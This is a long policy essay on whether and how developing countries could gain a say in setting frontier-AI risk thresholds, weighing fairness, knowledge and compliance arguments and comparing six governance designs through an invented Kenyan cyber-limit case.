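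These governments could probably agree more easily on how to set risk thresholds than on what the thresholds should be. Barbados, Pakistan and South Africa all want wider participation in making the rules, and India might accept it if its own developers stayed free to work. A joint demand for a strict threshold would be harder to agree on, because Nigeria would have to be persuaded that it wasn't paranoid and Argentina would probably refuse.

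The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Unlike their predecessors, the co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027. A developing country that wants thresholds among those priorities will have to propose them during these talks. It may not get another chance soon. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting.

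## Would wider representation make thresholds safer?

Thresholds might not improve even if developing countries put them on the UN's agenda in 2027 and win a share in setting them. Supporters of wider representation argue that it is fair, that it would bring in knowledge that testers lack, and that states keep rules they helped to write. The last two are reasons to expect safer thresholds, but fairness is not, because a fair procedure can still produce a dangerous limit.

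### Fairness

The argument from fairness runs as follows:

1. How much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement.
2. Frontier AI exposes people in every country to some of the risk.
3. People whom a decision exposes to a serious risk should share in making it.
4. Most of these people have no share in setting thresholds, so they should get one.

Few people would deny that setting a risk threshold involves value judgements. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) quotes the European Commission's view that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility". The harder question is whether being exposed to a risk entitles people to a share in the decision.

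Democratic theorists use the term "all-affected principle" for the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to Roman law and illustrates it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries and worsens in others. Even if every American approved, people elsewhere would face worse storms without having had a say. A company that releases a frontier model from California is in a similar position, except that the harm is only a possibility.

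Democracies normally give the vote to people who live in their territory. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, argues that living nearby mattered only because neighbours used to affect each other more often and more deeply than people farther away did. Since people now affect others across the world, he would let distant people vote, at least on the kinds of law that regularly affect them.

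The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend participation very far. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that if people's right to take part rests on their interests, it is not obvious why everyone should have an equal right. If an outbreak would kill forty times as many people in one country as in another, citizens of the country with more deaths could claim a larger say. The developer's home country could reply that it has the most jobs at stake. Giving everyone an equal say may be the best available compromise, since there is no agreed way to compare these stakes.

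*Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the theorist F. G. Whelan, who argued that democracy cannot settle who gets to vote, because a vote on the question would already need a group of voters. This problem is serious for a dam or a trade tariff, but less so for a pathogen that could reach anyone.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects the principle as a general rule. She borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may care deeply about whom someone marries but get no vote on it. The comparison with AI is weak, because a person has a right to turn down a suitor, whereas no company has a right to expose strangers to a pandemic. Valentini's broader point is harder to answer. She thinks being affected often entitles people to have their interests considered, but not to decide. A conscientious regulator in Washington might protect people in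 Dhaka without giving them a vote. But it would have to know how they weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, and American voters give it little reason to find out.

Fung and Gray also describe more modest uses of the principle. It can serve as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision seriously affects people who cannot influence it. Influence can also take forms other than a vote, such as a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. Fairness is therefore a strong reason to give developing countries a voice, but it justifies a vote only if one accepts something closer to Goodin's view.

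Even then, the principle gives rights to people, while seats at the UN go to governments, which may not share their citizens' priorities. One vote per state also gives each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people more than 100,000 times the voting weight of an Indian. These are good reasons to involve parliaments, patients' groups and independent scientists as well as diplomats, but not to leave the decision with companies, which represent the people of Tuvalu and India even less.

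### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge is that some hazards depend on local conditions, that current testers miss some of these hazards, that people who live with those conditions would notice them, and that a seat would let those people change the threshold.

*Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) offers some support for the claim that testers miss things. It summarises two discussions held in February 2026 with speakers from Brazil, India and elsewhere. Participants described an AI system that justified discriminatory social practices when someone phrased the question in a certain way. They also said that many regions lack the language data and evaluation standards needed to test models properly. These are participants' accounts rather than test results.

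They are less informative about pathogen or hacking thresholds. Many participants, particularly those from the Global South, associated safety first with harms that are already happening, and the discussions included a warning that too much attention to frontier risks could obscure those harms. So new members might mainly change which hazards get a threshold. Whether that makes people safer depends on what the additional thresholds prevent and whether they take evaluators away from catastrophic risks.

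A company could also get local knowledge without sharing any authority, for example by hiring a Kenyan epidemiologist, who would probably know more about Kenyan hospitals than a diplomat in Geneva does. This is a good objection to treating a government's seat as a source of expertise. But a consultant mostly answers the questions a client asks, and the client can ignore the answers or keep them private. An official with a right to a public reply can ask why the company assumed that hospitals would isolate patients within two days, and doesn't need decision-making power to do so.

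Some test results are too dangerous to share with every government. Governments that cannot see them can still debate how much risk is acceptable, but they cannot correct mistakes in the evidence. This weakens the argument that wider representation would make thresholds safer by adding knowledge. Trusted evaluators from several countries could check the restricted material for everyone else, and developers could safely publish a study's size, its range of uncertainty and its assumptions about hospitals. Excluding local testers would not keep every dangerous weakness secret, because they may discover some themselves.

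### Compliance

A shared threshold works only if governments keep to it, and they may be more willing to keep rules they helped write. Elsig and Milewicz offer two possible reasons in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*. Diplomats who draft part of a text want it to succeed, and those who have traded concessions feel obliged to honour the bargain. A Brazilian negotiator of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, was pleased to find that one article repeated his government's instructions almost word for word.

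To test the idea, Elsig and Milewicz examined 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States with larger missions to the UN were more likely to sign. They then studied a smaller set of prominent treaties for which they could count the delegates at the talks. Each additional delegate made a state between 1.5% and 5.3% more likely to sign, depending on the statistical model. But they found no robust effect on ratification, the step by which a state accepts a treaty as binding.

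In the three months after the September 2001 attacks, the number of signatories to a UN convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131, but many of the new signatories took a long time to ratify it. Diplomats had persuaded their governments to sign, whereas ratification depended on parliaments and domestic politics. The study also did not measure whether states obeyed the treaties afterwards. And a government that already likes a treaty may send more delegates, so delegation size might not be what leads it to sign. The evidence suggests that taking part makes governments more willing to sign, but it does not show that they comply better.

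Critics of wider participation fear that the more governments have to agree on a treaty, the weaker its requirements will be, so even perfect compliance may achieve little. A standard example is a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested how far this fear is justified, using more than 200 global environmental treaties. They found that:

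- treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer ratifications;
- monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect;
- financial or technical assistance attracted substantially more members, and procedures for settling disputes also helped.

Bernauer and colleagues concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members. This is only partly reassuring for AI. A treaty could apparently provide for inspectors without deterring states, and it could attract developing countries by paying for laboratories and evaluators. But a numerical threshold is a very specific obligation, and specific obligations were the one feature that did deter members. The study also covers only treaties that governments concluded, so it misses any talks that collapsed because the problem was too hard. And it measures who joined treaties rather than who wrote them.

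More participants can also slow negotiations down, and AI is changing quickly. But small groups have been slow too. Neither the Seoul signatories nor the smaller Paris group has produced a shared threshold. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. That objection is stronger against asking 190 governments to approve every model than against asking them to agree on a few risk limits and revise them every few years.

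### Countries without frontier developers

Another weakness of the argument from compliance is that thresholds mainly bind developers in the United States and China, so a government without a frontier developer may have nothing to comply with. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, give the fullest reply. They argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect whether anyone builds very capable AI that pursues goals humans did not intend. Singapore is rich, however, so its example is weak evidence about poorer countries.

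Abungu and colleagues describe three technical ways this could happen. A country might host the computers a developer uses to train a frontier model. It might supply the workers whose ratings teach models how to behave. Or its programmers might make an open-weight model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. Governments could respond to fine-tuning by requiring developers who modify the most advanced models to assess the risks and disclose any problems.

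Events since 2023 support some of these claims more than others. Investment in computing has grown, and Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India. But the best-known sites for training frontier models are still in the United States and China.

Human ratings probably constrain AI development less than they once did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that its R1 model had learned to reason largely from tasks that a computer could mark. Abungu and colleagues had acknowledged that other training methods might displace human feedback. Even when rating work was essential, it gave the workers' governments little leverage, because a company could move it to another country.

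The point about fine-tuning has held up best. Developers still release powerful open-weight models, and a skilled team in Bengaluru or Lagos can modify one without the original developer's help. So developing countries have something to comply with, and a limit covering only the United States and China would leave gaps. But a government's signature is of limited use if its police and regulators cannot find the people doing the fine-tuning.

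Abungu and colleagues also argue that developing countries have often changed international rules through diplomacy. In 2001, an African-led campaign at the World Trade Organization won a declaration confirming that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India successfully pressed for rich countries to take the lead in cutting emissions. The agreement only encouraged developing countries to move towards similar targets.

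These were defensible successes, but in both cases developing countries won lighter obligations. Lighter obligations can work for climate change because larger cuts in Germany can offset smaller ones in India. They are riskier for AI models that could help someone make a pathogen, since a model released under one lax government could be used to cause a pandemic whatever other governments did.

Abungu and colleagues warned that if developing countries came to see very capable AI as essential for growth, they might support looser international rules and relax their own. No treaty on frontier AI exists to test this prediction, but Nigeria's dismissal of "paranoia" and Argentina's promise of limited liability in September 2026 are consistent with it. Abungu and colleagues also predicted that shutting countries out would create suspicion and leave any agreement with weak support. Pakistan's complaint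 about "gatekeeping" fits that prediction. Developing countries have so far shown more ability to undermine a future agreement than to tighten current thresholds, which is still a good reason to involve them early.

### Stricter, looser or more legitimate

Developing countries have reasons to want both stricter and looser thresholds. Those with weak hospitals have reason to want strict limits on pathogen risks. But LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, writes that these countries worry less about misuse than about "missed use", meaning losing AI's benefits for farming, health and education. He warns that licensing rules designed for Brussels or Beijing could hold back start-ups in Nairobi.

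The result depends on who joins. Suppose five governments vote on how rare an additional pathogen attack must be, and they prefer limits of one attack in 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 years. If each votes for whichever option is closer to its own preference, the middle limit of one attack in 300 years wins. Four more governments then join.

| Limits the four new governments prefer (one attack in … years) | Winning limit among all nine | Change |
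|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 100, 100 | One in 100 years | Looser |
| 50, 100, 1,000, 2,000 | One in 300 years | None |
| 1,000, 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 | One in 1,000 years | Stricter |

The effect of adding members also depends on the decision rule. If a limit needs everyone's consent and companies may release models while no limit exists, the government that wants the loosest limit can hold out for it. Adding members can then only loosen the limit or leave it unchanged. If companies instead had to wait until everyone agreed, the strictest government would have the advantage. The fear that more members mean weaker rules is therefore well founded under the first arrangement, which is closer to how international talks on AI work now.

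Some governments might also want a say in setting thresholds for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as controlling what their citizens read and write. A threshold for harmful manipulation could give a government an excuse to label criticism as manipulation. Even safeguards against pathogens, such as identity checks and monitoring of conversations, could help a government watch dissidents. Negotiators can reduce this danger by limiting thresholds to narrowly defined physical harms and restricting what companies may hand over to the police. Excluding developing countries would not remove the danger, as Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance showed.

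In the example where the limit stays at one in 300 years, adding four members doesn't change the permitted risk, but nine governments have chosen it instead of five. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes between judging AI governance by whether the affected public had a say and judging it by whether the results are good. A threshold can become more legitimate without becoming safer, and a small group of experts could set a safer threshold without involving most of the world.

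Greater legitimacy might still improve safety later if it made governments more willing to enforce the limit. That effect is uncertain because the evidence on compliance is weak. Jongen and Scholte's ICANN survey also suggests that people's sense of legitimacy may not depend much on equal influence.

Why someone supports representation therefore affects how much of it they should support. Someone who cares mainly about fairness has to accept a looser limit if a fair vote produces one. Someone who cares only about safety has good reason to give Bangladesh's epidemiologists a voice, but would want to know how the country's government intended to vote before giving that government one of the nine votes.

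## Which arrangements could give developing countries a real say?

This section uses an invented case to compare six procedures that could give a government a say over AI thresholds.

Suppose a Californian company will not release a model that can break into more than 10% of a set of well-defended test networks without human help. On 1 March 2027 it announces that it will raise this limit to 30% on 1 June. It argues that defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, and assumes that organisations install each fix within 14 days. If Kenya's main mobile-money operator needs 60 days, attackers would have more than four times as long to use a flaw against it as the company assumes.

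At present, Kenya could write to the company or raise the problem in the international network of testing institutes. The company would not have to answer, and the new limit would take effect in June.

### A duty to consult affected countries

Under this design, the company would have to send its proposal and its main assumptions to affected governments and give them, say, 60 days to reply. Kenya would report by 30 April that the 14-day assumption is wrong there. If the company went ahead anyway, it would have to publish its reasons before 1 June. It might instead change the plan, for example by warning slower operators about flaws earlier.

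The nearest precedent is the rule that ICANN's board must explain any refusal to follow governments' advice. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues) proposes something similar but weaker for AI summits. After each summit, the organisers would ask governments that did not attend to comment on the resolutions and suggest topics for the next one. Applying this to companies would take a law or another voluntary promise like the Seoul commitments. California could add the duty to SB 53, which already requires developers to publish and explain changes to their thresholds. However, the federal government might object to a state arranging consultations with foreign governments.

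The rule would also have to define which countries count as affected, since a cyberattack can hit any country and a company could reasonably refuse to answer 190 separate letters. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible test. It counts a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs a country 5% of its GDP, and it asks developers to adopt a relative measure like this. For Sierra Leone, 5% is about $350 million, and for Kenya about $6 billion. Both are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though California's fixed limit of $1 billion would cover smaller losses in Kenya than the 5% test would. For the United States, 5% is $1.5 trillion, so developers would need to keep a fixed limit as well.

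Consultation would take up the time of a few Kenyan officials and could delay the company by two or three months. The main weakness is that the company could publish a poor reason and go ahead. A company could also escape the duty by not setting a limit, since it would then have nothing to change. Ireri and colleagues note that in early 2026 Anthropic's policy concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, not on hacking.

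### Regional evaluation institutes

Kenya's objection would carry more weight with test results behind it. A regional institute with access to the model from 1 March could build copies of typical African mobile-money networks that are two months behind on security fixes, and let the model attack them. If the model broke into half of these networks but only a quarter of those in the company's test, the company's test would understate the danger in Africa. The institute could report this to the company and African governments by the end of April, but the company would still make the decision.

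Several groups want an institute like this. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the whole continent. Orembo would run it through the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could staff their own. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) suggests a permanent task force under the Africa AI Council instead. Smart Africa, the alliance that started the council, wanted to place state regulators over AFRINIC, so evaluators would have reason to ask for guarantees of independence.

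South Africa has suggested a different group of countries, BRICS. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that President Cyril Ramaphosa asked its members in September to set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, along with mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Chinese developers might cooperate with such a body, but an American company would probably hesitate to show an unreleased hacking model to an institute that answers partly to China and Russia.

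Smaller efforts have begun in Eswatini and Southeast Asia. In October, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner organisation launched a centre that plans to set up a laboratory to test AI systems against local conditions, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). Southeast Asian governments have an AI safety network, which Malaysia promoted when it chaired ASEAN, the regional bloc, in 2025.

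None of this would be ready for the June deadline. Podar and colleagues want a feasibility study within six months and implementation plans within two years. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that a regional body would be quicker and cheaper than separate national ones, which can take two years or longer to set up. They also argue that an expert working group could start at once. Kenya could probably get advice but no tests from such a group in March 2027.

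Computing costs look manageable. Ireri and colleagues estimate that one project on a leading commercial model could cost $6,000 a month in fees, based on 50 million tokens (fragments of text) at a minimum of $10 per million. Those inputs give only $500, so the higher figure must reflect heavier use or higher prices. Second-hand hardware for the largest open-weight models costs from $40,000 to more than $300,000. Twenty evaluators, at an illustrative $75,000 each, would cost $1.5 million a year, so most of the budget would go on staff.

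The main weakness of an evaluation institute would be its access to models. African panellists asked for access to models for evaluation at the meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, but Orembo points out that even the established institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with companies. A company that disliked the institute's results could stop cooperating. AFRINIC, the closest precedent among the regional internet registries, had its own supply of addresses to manage, whereas an evaluation institute would have to ask companies for access to every model.

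Political support is also limited. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries in a 2024 index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* warns that the continent's plans for governing AI will remain aspirations without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing. The warning applies more to building African models than to testing foreign ones, because evaluators can often test models over the internet.

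### Ten years of salaries

Brazil's registry sends the same engineers to the IETF year after year, and travel fellowships cannot pay for that continuity. An equivalent for AI would fund permanent posts in a Kenyan ministry, university or security team. Five specialists at an illustrative $80,000 each, including equipment and travel, would cost $400,000 a year, or $4 million over a decade.

By their third year, these specialists would know the company's framework and some of the people who wrote it. They could spot the 14-day assumption on the day of the announcement and send the company data on how long Kenyan operators actually take. They might have warned the company while it was drafting the proposal. The company would not have to answer them, but they would make almost every other arrangement more useful.

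Existing proposals cover parts of this, but none guarantees ten years of salaries. Podar and colleagues recommend fellowships and partnerships between institutions. Ireri and colleagues ask African governments to fund local safety research, and ask developers to offer computing grants, access to models and mentoring. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggest a voluntary trust fund, mainly for computing, data and skills.

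Training could include practice attacks. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a meeting in New Delhi where Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that countries with less capacity could learn to defend themselves through exercises with large technology companies. Kenya's mobile-money operator would benefit from such exercises whatever happened to the risk threshold.

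The specialists might leave, since an AI company could pay several times their salaries. Evaluators whose computing grants came from a developer would also have a reason not to criticise it. Money from several governments, paid to an institution rather than to individuals, would reduce both risks but not remove them.

### Conditions set by importing countries

Kenya could also decide what the company may sell to Kenyans. Parliament would first have to pass a law, which might take a year or two. A regulator could then respond to the March announcement by ruling that any model offered in Kenya must stay within the old 10% limit. The Communications Authority, which already runs a supervised testing scheme for new AI applications, would be an obvious choice of regulator.

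This resembles Kenya's authority over .ke, but it would not protect the mobile-money operator from an attacker abroad. The regulator could instead require the company to test the operator's software with the new model and help fix any flaws at least 60 days before releasing the model anywhere. The company could refuse and leave the Kenyan market, but this condition would cost it less than keeping the old limit and would address the danger of attacks from abroad.

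Several sources support national rules. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) recommends national oversight mechanisms and cites Kenya as one example of the harm that weak institutions cause. Ireri and colleagues want African laws to include detailed evaluation requirements in proportion to the risk. At the New Delhi meeting, the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo warned that rules have no effect without an agency that can enforce them. Singapore's Josephine Teo acknowledged that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems from elsewhere.

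Developing countries would have a better chance of influencing thresholds if they negotiated together. Segun and colleagues propose an annual African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. Speakers at a forum in Lomé thought Africa's data could give the continent bargaining power if governments coordinated control over that data, according to TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority*. Data in African languages could help a company sell a better chatbot, but the company does not need it to build a model that can hack, so offering the data may have little influence on a threshold for hacking ability.

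Kenya would need a regulator with technical staff to enforce the condition, and Kenyan businesses might lose a useful tool if the company withdrew. The US government could also treat the condition as a trade barrier. The Kenyan government would have to decide whether the added safety outweighed these drawbacks, but it could impose the condition without anyone's permission.

### Votes on a standards body

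Suppose a standards body has fifteen seats: five for developers, five for their home governments and five for other countries, including Kenya. Raising a risk limit takes ten votes. Kenya could block an increase by persuading the other four countries in its group and one more member to vote against it, leaving at most nine votes in favour. If the rules also required a majority within each group, Kenya and two of the other four countries could block the increase without support from developers or home governments.

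The same voting rule would let six developers and home governments block a tighter limit if the original 10% turned out to be too lax. A safer rule would require ten votes to loosen a limit but only eight to tighten it.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the nearest precedent from internet governance. ISO, which publishes international standards for industry, gives one vote to each national body taking part in a committee. But a report described by the news site iAfrica found that European and North American experts dominate the AI committees ISO shares with the electrical standards body IEC.

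So far, neither the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning nor the institution suggested in the Call for Control includes reserved votes for developing countries. Kenya would need perhaps two or three full-time specialists to use a seat well, plus money for its share of the running costs.

The main obstacle is that companies and powerful governments would have to accept a body that could outvote them. They might agree if membership gave companies access to many markets through a single approval. A developer that lost a vote could still leave the body and raise its risk limit, unless a law or treaty made the decision binding.

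### A workstream in the Global Dialogue

*The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026), published a few days before the first Global Dialogue, proposed a permanent workstream on catastrophic and frontier risks. It would have regionally balanced membership and could commission independent technical assessments. The workstream would also give governments and researchers from outside the richest countries a formal way to shape the definitions of risk instead of taking them from companies.

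If it already existed in March 2027, Kenya could ask it to assess the company's proposal. Experts from several regions might compare how long banks, hospitals and power companies take to fix known flaws. They could present early results at the Dialogue on 3 and 4 May, but a full assessment would probably take until September. By then the new limit would have been in force for three months, but Kenya and other governments could use the findings when the company next wanted to change it.

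The workstream does not exist, so Kenya would first have to ask governments to create it, either in the talks before the May meeting or later at the General Assembly. Camelli and de Mooij explain that the UN designed the Dialogue as a two-day annual meeting without negotiations and gave it no new money from the regular budget. Even so, the talks among governments planned for 2027 give Kenya a better opening than it had in 2026.

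Camelli and de Mooij suggest a more ambitious 24-month process. Governments would spend six months setting priorities, a year discussing the evidence and six months drafting a roadmap. It would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared categories of risk and minimum standards for disclosure. If governments started in May 2027, they would finish in May 2029. That timeline is too slow for one company's cyber limit but could suit a risk threshold.

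The closest precedent for a workstream with a small staff and a few commissioned studies is the Internet Governance Forum. The workstream would have the same main weakness, because it would have no authority over the companies it discussed. It might also cost about as much as the Forum, roughly $2 million a year. If AI developers paid for it, they could come to influence which studies it commissioned.

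### Comparing and combining the designs

The times and costs in the table are rough estimates. They assume that work starts in early 2027.

| Design | Level of influence | When Kenya could first use it | Cost | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | Voice | Months after a company promise, longer for a law | Low: a few officials | The companies, or lawmakers in their home country |
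| Regional institute | Voice, with its own evidence | An advisory group within months, tests in two years or more | About $2 million a year | The companies, for access to models |
| Ten years of salaries | Presence, and a better-informed voice | Two to three years | About $400,000 a year for five people | None |
| Conditions on deployment | Control over domestic sales | One to two years | A technical regulator, and possible loss of products | None, though companies may withdraw |
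| Votes on a standards body | Vote | Several years | Two or three specialists, plus a share of running costs | The companies and the United States, and China for global coverage |
| Global Dialogue workstream | Voice | Late 2027 at the earliest | About $2 million a year, shared | None if the General Assembly votes for it; the companies for private data |

Kenya can start paying specialists and drafting a law without waiting for anyone else. A law could then strengthen the other designs. Kenya and its neighbours could allow a company to sell its most capable models only if it gave a regional institute access before release and answered the institute's objections in writing, so access would no longer be voluntary. The institute could send its results to the workstream, where governments could use them to negotiate a common limit.

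Some combinations of these arrangements could cause problems. If Kenya joined a standards body whose decisions bound its members, it might have to give up a stricter national limit. It would be better off with a common minimum that each country could tighten for its own market. A regional institute that advised governments on what to ban while depending on companies for access would need written guarantees that a critical report would not end the cooperation.

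Most of these arrangements do not need a treaty. A company can promise to consult, a donor can pay salaries, a parliament can regulate sales, and the General Assembly can create a workstream by resolution. African states could found an institute through the African Union or by a simpler agreement, though a treaty could give it legal protections that AFRINIC lacked. They could also pass matching national laws on deployment instead of negotiating a regional treaty.

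A body with voting seats for developing countries could bind every frontier developer only if governments gave its decisions legal force. A private body could bind its members by contract, but only while they chose to stay. To stop the Californian company from leaving after it lost the vote, the United States would have to write the body's decisions into its own law or join a treaty that did so. Joining a treaty normally requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. China would have to accept the same decisions for them to cover the company's Chinese rivals.
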